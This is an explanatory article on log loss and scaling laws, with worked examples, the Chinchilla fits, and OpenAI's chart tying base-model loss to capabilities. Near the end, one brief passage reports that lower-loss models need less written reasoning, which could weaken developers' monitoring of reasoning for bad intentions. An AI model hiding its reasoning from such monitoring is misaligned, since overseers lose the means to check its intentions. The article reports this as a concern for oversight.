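# Log loss and capability: why equal falls in a language model's loss bring unequal gains in what it can do

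## What does log loss measure, and what does it cost to lower it?

A language model is a program that reads text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. A token is usually a word or part of a word. During pretraining, developers run the model on text that often totals trillions of tokens, and keep adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to give more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which developers then turn into an assistant by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

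Log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, is the score that pretraining reduces. Each token in a text is scored by the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it just before it appeared, and the log loss is the average of these scores over all the tokens. It falls smoothly as developers spend more on training, but what the models can do changes much less evenly. A fall of a given size has sometimes brought no gain that anyone noticed, and at other times a new skill.

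### One sentence, worked through

Suppose a model has read "The" and must predict the rest of "The kettle is on the stove". The probabilities in the table are invented. The last column gives each word's length in bytes, with one byte for each letter and one for the space before the word.

| Token | Probability | Minus natural log (nats) | Minus log base 2 (bits) | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.001 | 6.91 | 9.97 | 7 |
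| is | 0.2 | 1.61 | 2.32 | 3 |
| on | 0.1 | 2.30 | 3.32 | 3 |
| the | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 4 |
| stove | 0.4 | 0.92 | 1.32 | 6 |
| Whole text | 0.000004 (product) | 12.43 (sum) | 17.93 (sum) | 23 |

The log loss is 12.43 divided by 5, or 2.49 nats per token. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. More than half of the total comes from "kettle", because almost any noun can follow "The". A token adds nothing to the total if the model gave it a probability of 1, and the amount it adds grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

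Perplexity is e raised to the log loss, here e^2.49, or about 12. A model that guessed among twelve equally likely tokens at every step would have about the same loss. Since the logarithm undoes the exponential, "log-perplexity" is another name for log loss. OpenAI used that name in a chart of its own base models published in November 2026. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the chart with a similar four-word sentence and adds that log-perplexity measures next-token prediction, not success at tasks.

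The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the five token probabilities, four in a million. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the sum in the last row is also minus the logarithm of that product. The inverse of the perplexity, 0.083, is the geometric mean of the five token probabilities, so raising it to the fifth power gives the same four in a million.

### Loss as the length of a code

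Log loss can also be read as a measure of compression. In 1948 Claude Shannon showed that a model of what is likely in a message determines how far anyone can compress it. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) explains this connection for language models using arithmetic coding, a method from the 1970s.

The sender and receiver have the same model. The sender divides the interval from 0 to 1 among all possible next tokens, giving each a slice as wide as its probability. The sender keeps the actual token's slice, divides it the same way for the next token, and repeats this until the text ends. In the example, the slice is 0.001 wide after "kettle" and 0.000004 wide after "stove". The receiver can recover the text from any number inside the final slice by repeating the same steps. Writing down such a number takes about 18 bits, plus one more for rounding,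 while ordinary storage, at 8 bits a byte, would take 184 bits.

The total log loss of a text is, up to rounding, the length of the shortest code that the model's predictions allow. Delétang and colleagues used Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of the English Wikipedia to 8.9 percent of their size, or about 0.71 bits for each byte of text. The standard program gzip reached 32.3 percent. The comparison leaves out the size of the model. Counting its parameters would make the compressed file about fourteen times as large as the original, so Llama 2 is impractical for compressing a single text of this size, but the 8.9 percent is still a valid measure of how well it predicts the text.

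No predictor could push the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Imagine that after "Would you like" half of all writers put "tea" and half "coffee". The best possible model gives each a probability of 0.5 and pays 0.69 nats. A model that gives "tea" 0.8 and "coffee" 0.2 pays 0.92 nats on average. The 0.69 is the irreducible loss, and the extra 0.22 is the reducible loss, the part that better prediction could still remove. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, use these names and give the general identity:

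log loss = entropy of the text + divergence between the true probabilities and the model's

The entropy is the irreducible part. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

The true probabilities of English are unknown, so every figure for the irreducible loss is an extrapolation from models that have not reached it. In 2020 Henighan and colleagues could not get a meaningful estimate for language, even from the largest models of the day. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates it at 0.593 bits per byte, compared with a loss of 0.638 for the best open base model measured, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base. If that estimate is right, only about 7 percent of that model's loss was reducible. But the estimate applies to 512-byte contexts, and the irreducible loss is generally lower for longer contexts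 because more preceding text makes the next word easier to guess.

### What is equal about equal falls

When a model's loss falls by 0.1 nats per token, the geometric mean of the probabilities it assigns to the text's actual tokens rises by a factor of e^0.1, about 1.105, whatever the text or starting loss. A drop from 3.0 to 2.9 nats raises that mean from 0.050 to 0.055, and a drop from 2.0 to 1.9 raises it from 0.135 to 0.150. Perplexity falls by 9.5 percent in both cases.

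The factor compounds over the length of a text. A text of 1,000 tokens becomes e^100 times as probable, which is roughly 3 followed by 43 zeros, and its code gets 144 bits shorter. Any particular text of that length is still extremely improbable, since a fall from 2.0 to 1.9 nats per token raises its probability from e^-2000 to only e^-1900. At this length, the multiplier is exactly e^100 for every fall of 0.1 nats per token.

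A fall in log loss gives the geometric mean of the factors by which the tokens' probabilities changed. It determines only the product of those factors, so some tokens may have become far more probable and others less so.

### The same model, a different number

The loss per token depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose another tokenizer splits "kettle" into "ket" and "tle", and a model gives these pieces probabilities of 0.002 and 0.5. Their product is 0.001, as before, so the total loss on the text is still 12.43 nats. But that total is now divided by six tokens instead of five, so the loss per token drops from 2.49 to 2.07 nats and the perplexity from 12 to just under 8, even though the model predicts the text no better.

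*Significance-Gain Pair Encoding for LLMs* (2026) compares a new way of building a tokenizer with the usual one. With the new method, perplexity on validation text fell by about 13 percent, from 313 to 271, but loss per character fell by only 1 percent. Loss per token fell by 0.14 nats, and about three fifths of that drop came from splitting the text into slightly shorter tokens.

Loss per token depends on the tokenizer, so the usual remedy is to measure bits per byte, which is the total log loss in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. For the kettle sentence, this is 17.93 divided by 23, or 0.78, under either tokenizer. Nats per token can be converted to bits per byte by dividing by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) and then by the average number of bytes in a token. *Parameter Golf* (2026), on a contest between very small models, gives that average as about 2.4 for a vocabulary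 of 1,024 tokens and 3.7 for one of 8,192. One bit per byte is therefore 1.66 nats per token with the smaller vocabulary and 2.56 with the larger, so two models with the same loss per byte can be far apart on a chart of loss per token.

Many papers describe bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, argue that this is not quite true. They consider models that have learned nothing and give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but a higher loss on each token. These effects do not cancel, so bits per byte varies with vocabulary size even among these models; on English web text, it is lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. They also examined one network design trained with 85 tokenizers on the same documents. Bits per byte on a benchmark's own text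 correlated only weakly with the benchmark score; the strongest of four correlations, on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, was -0.30.

The objection matters to people who choose tokenizers. It is weaker against bits per byte as a measure of prediction, because two models that give a text the same probability get the same score, however they split it into tokens. It doesn't apply to comparisons that keep the tokenizer fixed, as most of the studies of loss and scale do within a single series of models.

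Loss depends at least as much on the test text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the loss of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, on nineteen kinds of text. The loss was 0.337 bits per byte on computer code from GitHub, 0.548 on old books from Project Gutenberg and 1.111 on a set of mathematics exercises. Code is full of repetition and fixed syntax, while the digits of an answer are hard to guess without working them out. A lower loss on one kind of text than on another may therefore be weak evidence that the model handles the first better.

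Lowering a model's loss on one kind of text can also lower it on others. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, then tested them on books and Wikipedia. As loss on the web pages fell, loss on the other texts fell with it, and the gap stayed roughly constant. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) did not assume that this holds in general, and built Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss separately on 546 domains of English and code, down to individual Reddit forums. Loss also depends on the text used for testing, so two companies' published losses can't be directly compared when each has tested on its own private text.

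### The price of each fall

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss on held-out text followed simple curves, some of them over more than seven orders of magnitude. A fitted formula that gives loss as a function of model size, data or compute is called a scaling law. Theirs were pure power laws. Doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95, provided that neither data nor compute was the limiting factor. With the best use of compute, the loss fell as compute to the power -0.05, so cutting the loss by a tenth took about eight times as much compute. The formulas allowed the loss to fall indefinitely toward zero, which Kaplan and colleagues knew could not last, since language has an entropy above zero. They made a rough guess that this entropy was 1.7 nats per token, based on the point where two of their curves contradicted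 each other.

Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and wrote the floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss of the finished base model on its training text. Because training used almost every token only once, L is a fair estimate of the loss on unseen text. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss. The second term is the loss added by having only N parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on only D tokens. The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

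Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours of a published chart, found that those constants did not fit them, and refitted the formula. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflated the data term by about 13 percent at typical sizes. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of summing them, as one of the original authors confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The corrected fit agrees with the 20 training tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and that their other two methods supported, whereas the original constants implied about 70.

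From here the cost of a fall is a matter of algebra. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations: for each token, two per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out the adjustment. For a given C, the loss is lowest where moving a little compute from data to parameters neither helps nor hurts, and that happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. Along this line of best choices both penalties shrink as the same power of compute, so that

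L - E is proportional to C^(-αβ/(α+β))

With the corrected constants, the exponent is -0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times as much compute. The next table applies the formula to successive falls of 0.1 nats. Its last column uses the unrounded original constants for comparison.

| Fall in loss (nats per token) | Compute needed at the end, corrected fit | Multiple of previous compute, corrected fit | Multiple, original fit |
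|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 to 2.4 | 3.7 × 10^20 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 to 2.3 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| 2.3 to 2.2 | 3.9 × 10^21 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| 2.2 to 2.1 | 2.1 × 10^22 | 5.5 | 4.1 |
| 2.1 to 2.0 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 12 | 6.2 |
| 2.0 to 1.9 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 85 | 13 |

Each row represents the same improvement in prediction, a factor of 1.105 per token, but requires a larger multiple of compute than the row before because the loss is closer to its floor, E. A fall of 0.1 removes 15 percent of the reducible loss at 2.5 and more than half at 2.0. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla itself, which used 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Under that formula, no amount of compute could lower the loss from 1.9 to 1.8, because 1.8 is below E, whereas under the original constants it would take 72 times the compute.

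The lower rows are uncertain because the two fits differ more than sixfold on the compute needed for the last step, even though their estimates of E differ by only 0.12 nats. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on E, which is large compared with the 0.08 nats left above the floor at a loss of 1.9. The constants also come from one laboratory's recipe and data in 2022. A better recipe reaches the same loss with less compute, so the table doesn't show how much compute a given loss takes today. The pattern of rising multiples will probably hold, because it follows from any formula with a floor and a power law above it.

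Later work gives more reasons to treat the floor, E, with care. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reanalyses six open models and finds that leaving E out, as some studies have done, changes the fitted exponent by nearly a factor of two. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues describes their full set of runs well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that when the formula is fitted only to the smaller runs, its predictions get worse the further it extrapolates to larger ones.

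*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of how such laws behave at small scale. The researchers fitted the formula to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and checked it on models of up to 268 million. The outcome depended on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training. With 4 combinations tried at each size, no law was visible. With 16 it was still too noisy to estimate, with 64 it was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and only with 256 was it accurate. Smaller models were more sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. A ragged curve from a small experiment may therefore reflect poor tuning more than any real irregularity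 in how loss falls.

Even with good tuning, estimates of the irreducible loss varied widely when Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times to independent samples of 128 runs each. As a result, the fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged farther from it. The regularity looks solid, and within the measured range it supports fairly precise predictions of what it will take to lower the loss by another 0.1 nats. Far beyond that range, the predictions depend mostly on the irreducible loss, which is the constant researchers know least well.

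### How much, but not what

Successive falls of 0.1 nats don't always bring smaller gains in capability as the loss nears its floor. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images, then adapted them to classify images. Classification kept improving smoothly with model size even where the loss on generating images had almost stopped falling. They suggested that much of the meaning in an image may lie in the last few bits. Text may not behave the same way, but Kaplan and colleagues, who first drew the curves for language, had already warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared the loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth in total without showing the particular inventions behind it.

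Very different changes in a model's predictions can lower its loss by the same amount. One model might lower its loss by 0.1 nats by making every token in a text 10.5 percent more probable. Another might achieve the same fall by making one token in every hundred 22,000 times as probable and leaving the other 99 unchanged. The average loss doesn't show which change took place or what the model had to learn to make it.

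## Which capabilities have appeared at which levels of loss?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained only to predict the next token of web pages. It could write several coherent paragraphs on one subject, which earlier models seldom managed. It could also attempt tasks that nobody had trained it for, though badly. It correctly answered 4 percent of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and scored 55 out of 100 on CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage.

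Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, cite those two results as the starting point for GPT-3. They reasoned that because log loss had fallen smoothly as models grew, and correlated well with success at many tasks, in-context learning might grow just as strongly. In-context learning is the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, the text a user gives the model. In its "few-shot" form, the prompt contains worked examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. The model's parameters stay fixed.

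The results of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, supported the guess. On TriviaQA, a quiz of factual questions, it answered 64.3 percent correctly when given only an instruction, 68.0 percent with one example and 71.2 percent with many. With many examples, it scored higher than the best systems trained specifically for the quiz and tested without reference material. It scored 85.0 on CoQA, but still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and on ANLI, which tests whether one statement follows from another.

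In-context learning was already present in models smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and found that performance on most tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose steadily with size when the prompt contained only an instruction, and faster when it included examples. GPT-3 probably drew attention because it was the first model whose in-context learning was good enough to compete with specially trained systems.

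### Three-digit addition

Arithmetic was an exception, which *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) highlights along with two similar cases. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8 percent right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80 percent.

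The power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020 predicts that the loss falls by roughly a sixth when a model grows from 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, and by roughly a sixth again when it grows from 13 to 175 billion. The law assumes ample training data, so the real falls may have been smaller. But accuracy on three-digit addition rose by 7 or 8 percentage points over the first step and by 72 over the second.

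The second case is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30 percent, while the full 280-billion-parameter model scored 60 percent. The third case is writing short programs. In a family of Google models, the share of programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

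Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than any one day. They picked these three cases to illustrate abrupt gains, so the cases give little evidence of how common such gains are. Brown and colleagues had found smooth gains on most tasks. All three scores count an answer as either right or wrong, which may make a gradual improvement look sudden.

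### The levels OpenAI published

Those results compare capability with the number of parameters. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures that compare capability directly with loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that AI developers mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor of text, and that loss is therefore the measure to track. OpenAI measured its base models' loss on some of its own program code, which it had kept out of training.

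The values below come from 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案 指標「パープレキシティ」の社内値を公開* (2026), a Japanese news report that lists every point in Pachocki's chart. The fourth column gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities for each value, assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, because Pachocki does not state the base.

| Date | Model | Log loss (nats per token) | Mean token probability | Pachocki's label |
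|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% | Fluent conversation |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% | Does better by thinking before it answers |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 | 40.3% | |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 | 40.5% | |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 41.6% | |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 | 40.6% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 | 40.9% | |
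| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 | 41.1% | |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 41.9% | Useful programmer |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 | 42.8% | |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 | 43.7% | Cybersecurity expert |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 | 45.7% | |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 46.7% | Solved a Millennium Prize problem |
| November 2026 | Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 48.1% | |

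All of these losses are far below 1.82 nats, the corrected estimate of the irreducible loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but that estimate is for a different text mixture and tokenizer.

Pachocki also ties two loss levels to capabilities in the essay's text. At about 0.91, GPT-4's level, chain-of-thought reasoning became productive, meaning the model did better when it wrote out intermediate steps before answering. That later led to "reasoning models" such as o1, which OpenAI trained to work this way. He reports the "emergence of transformative capabilities in fields like cybersecurity and mathematics" below 0.8, in a passage that *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes. The chart puts the cybersecurity expert at 0.828, so 0.8 is a round number rather than a measured threshold.

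Pachocki's best evidence for a sudden change comes from an internal OpenAI evaluation in which models work on unsolved mathematics problems. He says breakthroughs began to come one after another once OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is closer to a controlled comparison than the labels are, because the model changed while the kind of problem stayed the same.

### Equal steps of 0.08 nats

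A fall of 0.08 nats in loss multiplies the mean token probability by 1.083. Repeated steps of that size from GPT-3.5 come close to several of Pachocki's labels.

| Fall in loss | Mean token probability | Models | What Pachocki links to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 to 0.91 | 37% to 40% | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | Writing out reasoning begins to help |
| 0.91 to 0.83 | 40% to 44% | GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Useful programming, then expert cybersecurity |
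| 0.83 to 0.75 | 44% to 47% | GPT-5.6 Sol to slightly beyond GPT-6.2 Astra | A Millennium Prize problem |
| 0.75 to 0.67 | 47% to 51% | The internal model is partway there | Further capabilities, not specified |

The rows represent equal improvements in prediction. The model that solved a famous problem in mathematics predicted the next token only a little better, on average, than GPT-3.5, which could hold a conversation. The perplexities were 2.1 and 2.7 respectively. There is no common unit for comparing fluent conversation with a mathematical proof, so how unequal the gains were is a matter of judgement, though few people would call them the same size.

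The steps also took very different amounts of time. GPT-5.6 Sol came more than three years after GPT-4, and GPT-6.2 Astra came four months later. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

Raschka finds it fascinating how well the chart still correlates with perceived real-world performance. The correlation is real, but it is weak evidence because both quantities improved over the same years. Almost anything else that OpenAI steadily improved would also correlate with performance.

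### What else changed between the levels

Pachocki's labels describe finished products, but the losses are those of the base models they were built on. As Kaplan notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. A model learns much of how to write code and solve science problems during this later training.

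GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 nats in February 2025. A year later, the base model of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 reached 0.871, which makes the average token only half a percent more probable. Pachocki calls the later model a useful programmer and gives the earlier one no label. The small drop in loss is unlikely to explain that difference, and the year of work on reinforcement learning and programming tools is a better explanation.

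The reasoning models o1 and o3 are a similar case. Their base models had losses of 0.904 and 0.902, both within about 0.01 of GPT-4's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. GPT-4's level of loss may have been a precondition for that progress, which would fit Pachocki's account. If so, models reached that level long before any had the capabilities it made possible.

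Pachocki does not say which problem the Millennium Prize label refers to. On September 8, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, for the case where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It had used an internal model substantially stronger than GPT-6 Astra, running as about 10,000 agents, or copies that work on their own. If Pachocki means this result, the capability at 0.761 is that of a very large team of agents, and one copy of the model answering one prompt might not have shown it.

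Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, allow a rough estimate of how much capability changes over time at a fixed loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted a linear formula that uses only the base model's loss and the release date to predict the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of capability that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. At a fixed loss, the predicted score rose by 6.9 points a year (95 percent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), about half the rate at which the best open-weight models were improving. If OpenAI's models behaved similarly, a capability matched to a loss of 0.87 in 2026 would have been matched to a lower loss in 2024. Ivanov is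 unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models.

### A small test on one company's code

Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI acknowledges its set of held-out code is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. One of his points is that developers have trained recent models more heavily on code, so loss on code could fall faster than loss in general. Mowshowitz doubts that the curve is an artefact. Ivanov's data are also evidence against the objection, at least for open-weight models. He measured loss on web text, on code and on a miscellaneous mixture, and the choice made little difference to his result. However, losses on single datasets agreed less well than losses on the mixtures, which is a reason for some caution about a small test drawn from one company's files.

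OpenAI increased its tokenizer's vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens in GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If GPT-4o's tokens covered 1 percent more code on average, that alone would raise the loss per token by 0.009 nats, as much as the published difference between the two models. The flat stretch after GPT-4 may therefore hide some real improvement. The tokenizer change cannot account for the steep fall in 2026, two years later.

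The levels also don't carry over directly to other companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer splits text into many more tokens per word, so an Anthropic model with a loss of 0.76 would not be equivalent to GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, which is true if the tokenizer is known and the models are tested on the same text.

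### The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, a range he extrapolated from recent progress. "I don't know what those capabilities will be," he writes, and he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today. He gives this forecast as part of his argument for common limits on development. The internal model's loss is 0.732, which is 0.032 nats above the top of the range. By comparison, the loss fell by 0.045 nats from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, two months apart.

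The window happens to include a loss of 0.693, which corresponds to a mean token probability of exactly 50 percent. That point has no special mathematical significance, because the mean is taken over very many tokens, most of which the model already predicts much better or much worse than that.

An OpenAI research report of November 10 found that models with lower loss can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers read the written reasoning to check for bad intentions, so Pachocki expects this monitoring to get worse as loss falls. He also thinks AI could bring a series of basic advances in pretraining as early as 2027, much as it has in mathematics.

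Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of the dangers of advanced AI, responded to the chart that nobody on Earth had "predicted which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis". This is a little unfair if taken literally, because the test text is private and people outside OpenAI had no such axis to make predictions on. Brown and colleagues correctly predicted in 2020 that in-context learning, a general ability, would grow as loss fell, but they did not predict the level at which a model would become an expert in cybersecurity or solve a Millennium Prize problem. Pachocki had all of OpenAI's measurements, but he attached those labels after the models existed, and his own forecast gives a level of loss without specifying a capability. Almost any impressive new ability that appeared near 0.69 would therefore seem to confirm it.

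## Why can a tiny fall in average loss hide a new capability?

Most tokens in a text are easy to predict. After "the United States of", for example, almost any model gives "America" a probability close to 1. The average loss therefore depends mainly on a minority of harder tokens. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) recorded the loss of Pythia, a family of open models, on each of about 10 million tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common but contributed little to the mean. Most of the mean came from tokens with losses of roughly 5 to 10 bits, where the model had given the right token a probability between about 3 percent and 0.1 percent.

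### One token in a thousand

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 calls for a certain skill, such as carrying a digit in a sum. A model that lacks the skill gives the right token a probability of 0.1 in those places. After more training it gives 0.9, and its predictions everywhere else stay the same. On the tokens that call for the skill, the loss falls by

ln(0.9 / 0.1) = ln 9 = 2.197 nats

The average over the whole text falls by a thousandth of that, or 0.0022 nats.

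The model now usually succeeds at something it usually failed at before, yet its loss has fallen by only about 0.002 nats, about half the 0.004-nat gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo in OpenAI's chart. Under the corrected version of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, a model at 2.0 nats would need about 7 percent more compute to achieve such a fall.

The fall in average loss equals the share of tokens that call for the skill, multiplied by the logarithm of the new probability over the old one. If one token in 100,000 calls for the skill and its probability rises ninefold, the loss falls by 0.000022 nats, too little to show in a loss published to three decimal places. On a page of sums where one token in five involves carrying, the same change in the model lowers the loss by 0.44 nats. Small changes in loss can also matter because errors multiply over long answers. Interconnects' *How scaling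 changes model behavior* adds that such changes could be disproportionately valuable, since the last few tokens a model gets wrong can decide a hard problem.

### The last bits

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, Gwern Branwen uses this kind of arithmetic in a theory of why pretraining works. Branwen follows an imaginary model through its training. At first its predictions are random, and it needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur lowers this to about 5 bits, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together lowers it below 3. At about 2 bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense.

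After that the gains become very small. A model with no grasp of pronouns gives "he" and "she" equal chances after "Janelle ate some ice cream, because". This adds one bit to its loss, or 0.014 bits per character over the 73 characters of Branwen's full sentence. Any human reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Some mistakes add even less: Branwen estimates under a ten-thousandth of a bit per character when someone is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later.

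Branwen concludes that "the last bits are deepest". Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common associations, its remaining errors involve cause and effect, common sense, or what one person knows about another's plans. Branwen compares this to human conduct. Nearly everyone can pick up a mug or climb stairs, and people differ mostly in rare decisions, where a single mistake can put someone in jail. A small fall in average loss may therefore matter a great deal if it reflects improvement on rare decisions like these.

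The argument is convincing for a perfect predictor. Some tokens can be predicted well only by reasoning, so a model that predicts every token as well as possible must be capable of that reasoning. But the next fall in loss need not come from better reasoning. Branwen also raised this doubt, suggesting that a model might spend its training "absorbing more and more literal data and facts", or that the signal from reasoning might be too faint amid the noise. Branwen concluded from GPT-3 that these obstacles had not prevented progress.

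Learning a single fact can lower the loss a lot. Suppose a model learns where a little-known footballer was born, and the probability it gives the town's name rises from 0.001 to 0.5. That lowers the loss by 6.2 nats each time the fact comes up. Raising the probability of the right pronoun from 0.5 to 1 lowers it by 0.69 nats, about a ninth as much. Pronouns matter more in total because they are so common, but facts about little-known footballers also add up because there are so many of them. Some of the remaining loss is noise that no model could remove. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, point out that the text alone can't show how much of the loss on a given word is noise, so human judges have to say how predictable the word was.

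*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives some direct evidence about what models learn late. It estimates when in training the loss on each token made its main drop. On average, tokens from books, papers and general web pages came first, mathematics and factual knowledge came in the middle, and explicit reasoning, question-answering and code came later. Tokens that a model can predict only from a long stretch of earlier text also came late. These findings fit Branwen's account, but rare tokens came late too, and predicting them may take only memorization. The order may also reflect how much of each kind of text was in the training mixture. So the last bits of loss probably reflect both harder reasoning and many rare facts.

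### Common skills first, rare skills later

Michaud and colleagues propose that what a model learns, whether facts or reasoning, comes in indivisible pieces. They call these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or some other basic ability. This section calls all of these "skills".

The theory rests on three hypotheses. A model has either learned a skill or not, and its loss depends only on which skills it has. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. Finally, the frequency with which text calls for each skill follows a power law. If k is a skill's rank in order of use, the share of tokens that call for it is

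p_k, proportional to k^-(1+a)

With a = 0.3, the tenth skill comes up about a twentieth as often as the first.

To get from here to the loss, suppose that each token depends on a single skill and that learning any skill lowers the loss on its tokens by the same amount, d nats. After the model has learned the first n skills, it still pays the extra d nats on every token that calls for one of the others:

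reducible loss = d × (p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + p_(n+3) + ...)

For large n, this sum is close to the integral of k^-(1+a) from n to infinity, which is proportional to n^-a. The reducible loss is therefore a smooth power law in the number of skills learned, even though the model gains each skill all at once.

The next table shows this calculation for a = 0.3. It is scaled so that a reducible loss of 1.0 corresponds to one unit of skills, which could be any number, such as 1,000. The last column compares the newest skill with the one the model had just learned at a loss of 1.0.

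| Fall in reducible loss | Skills at the end (units) | Skills added (units) | How many times rarer the newest skill is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 to 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.6 to 0.5 | 10 | 4.6 | 20 |
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 214 | 158 | 1,070 |
| 0.2 to 0.1 | 2,154 | about 1,900 | 21,500 |

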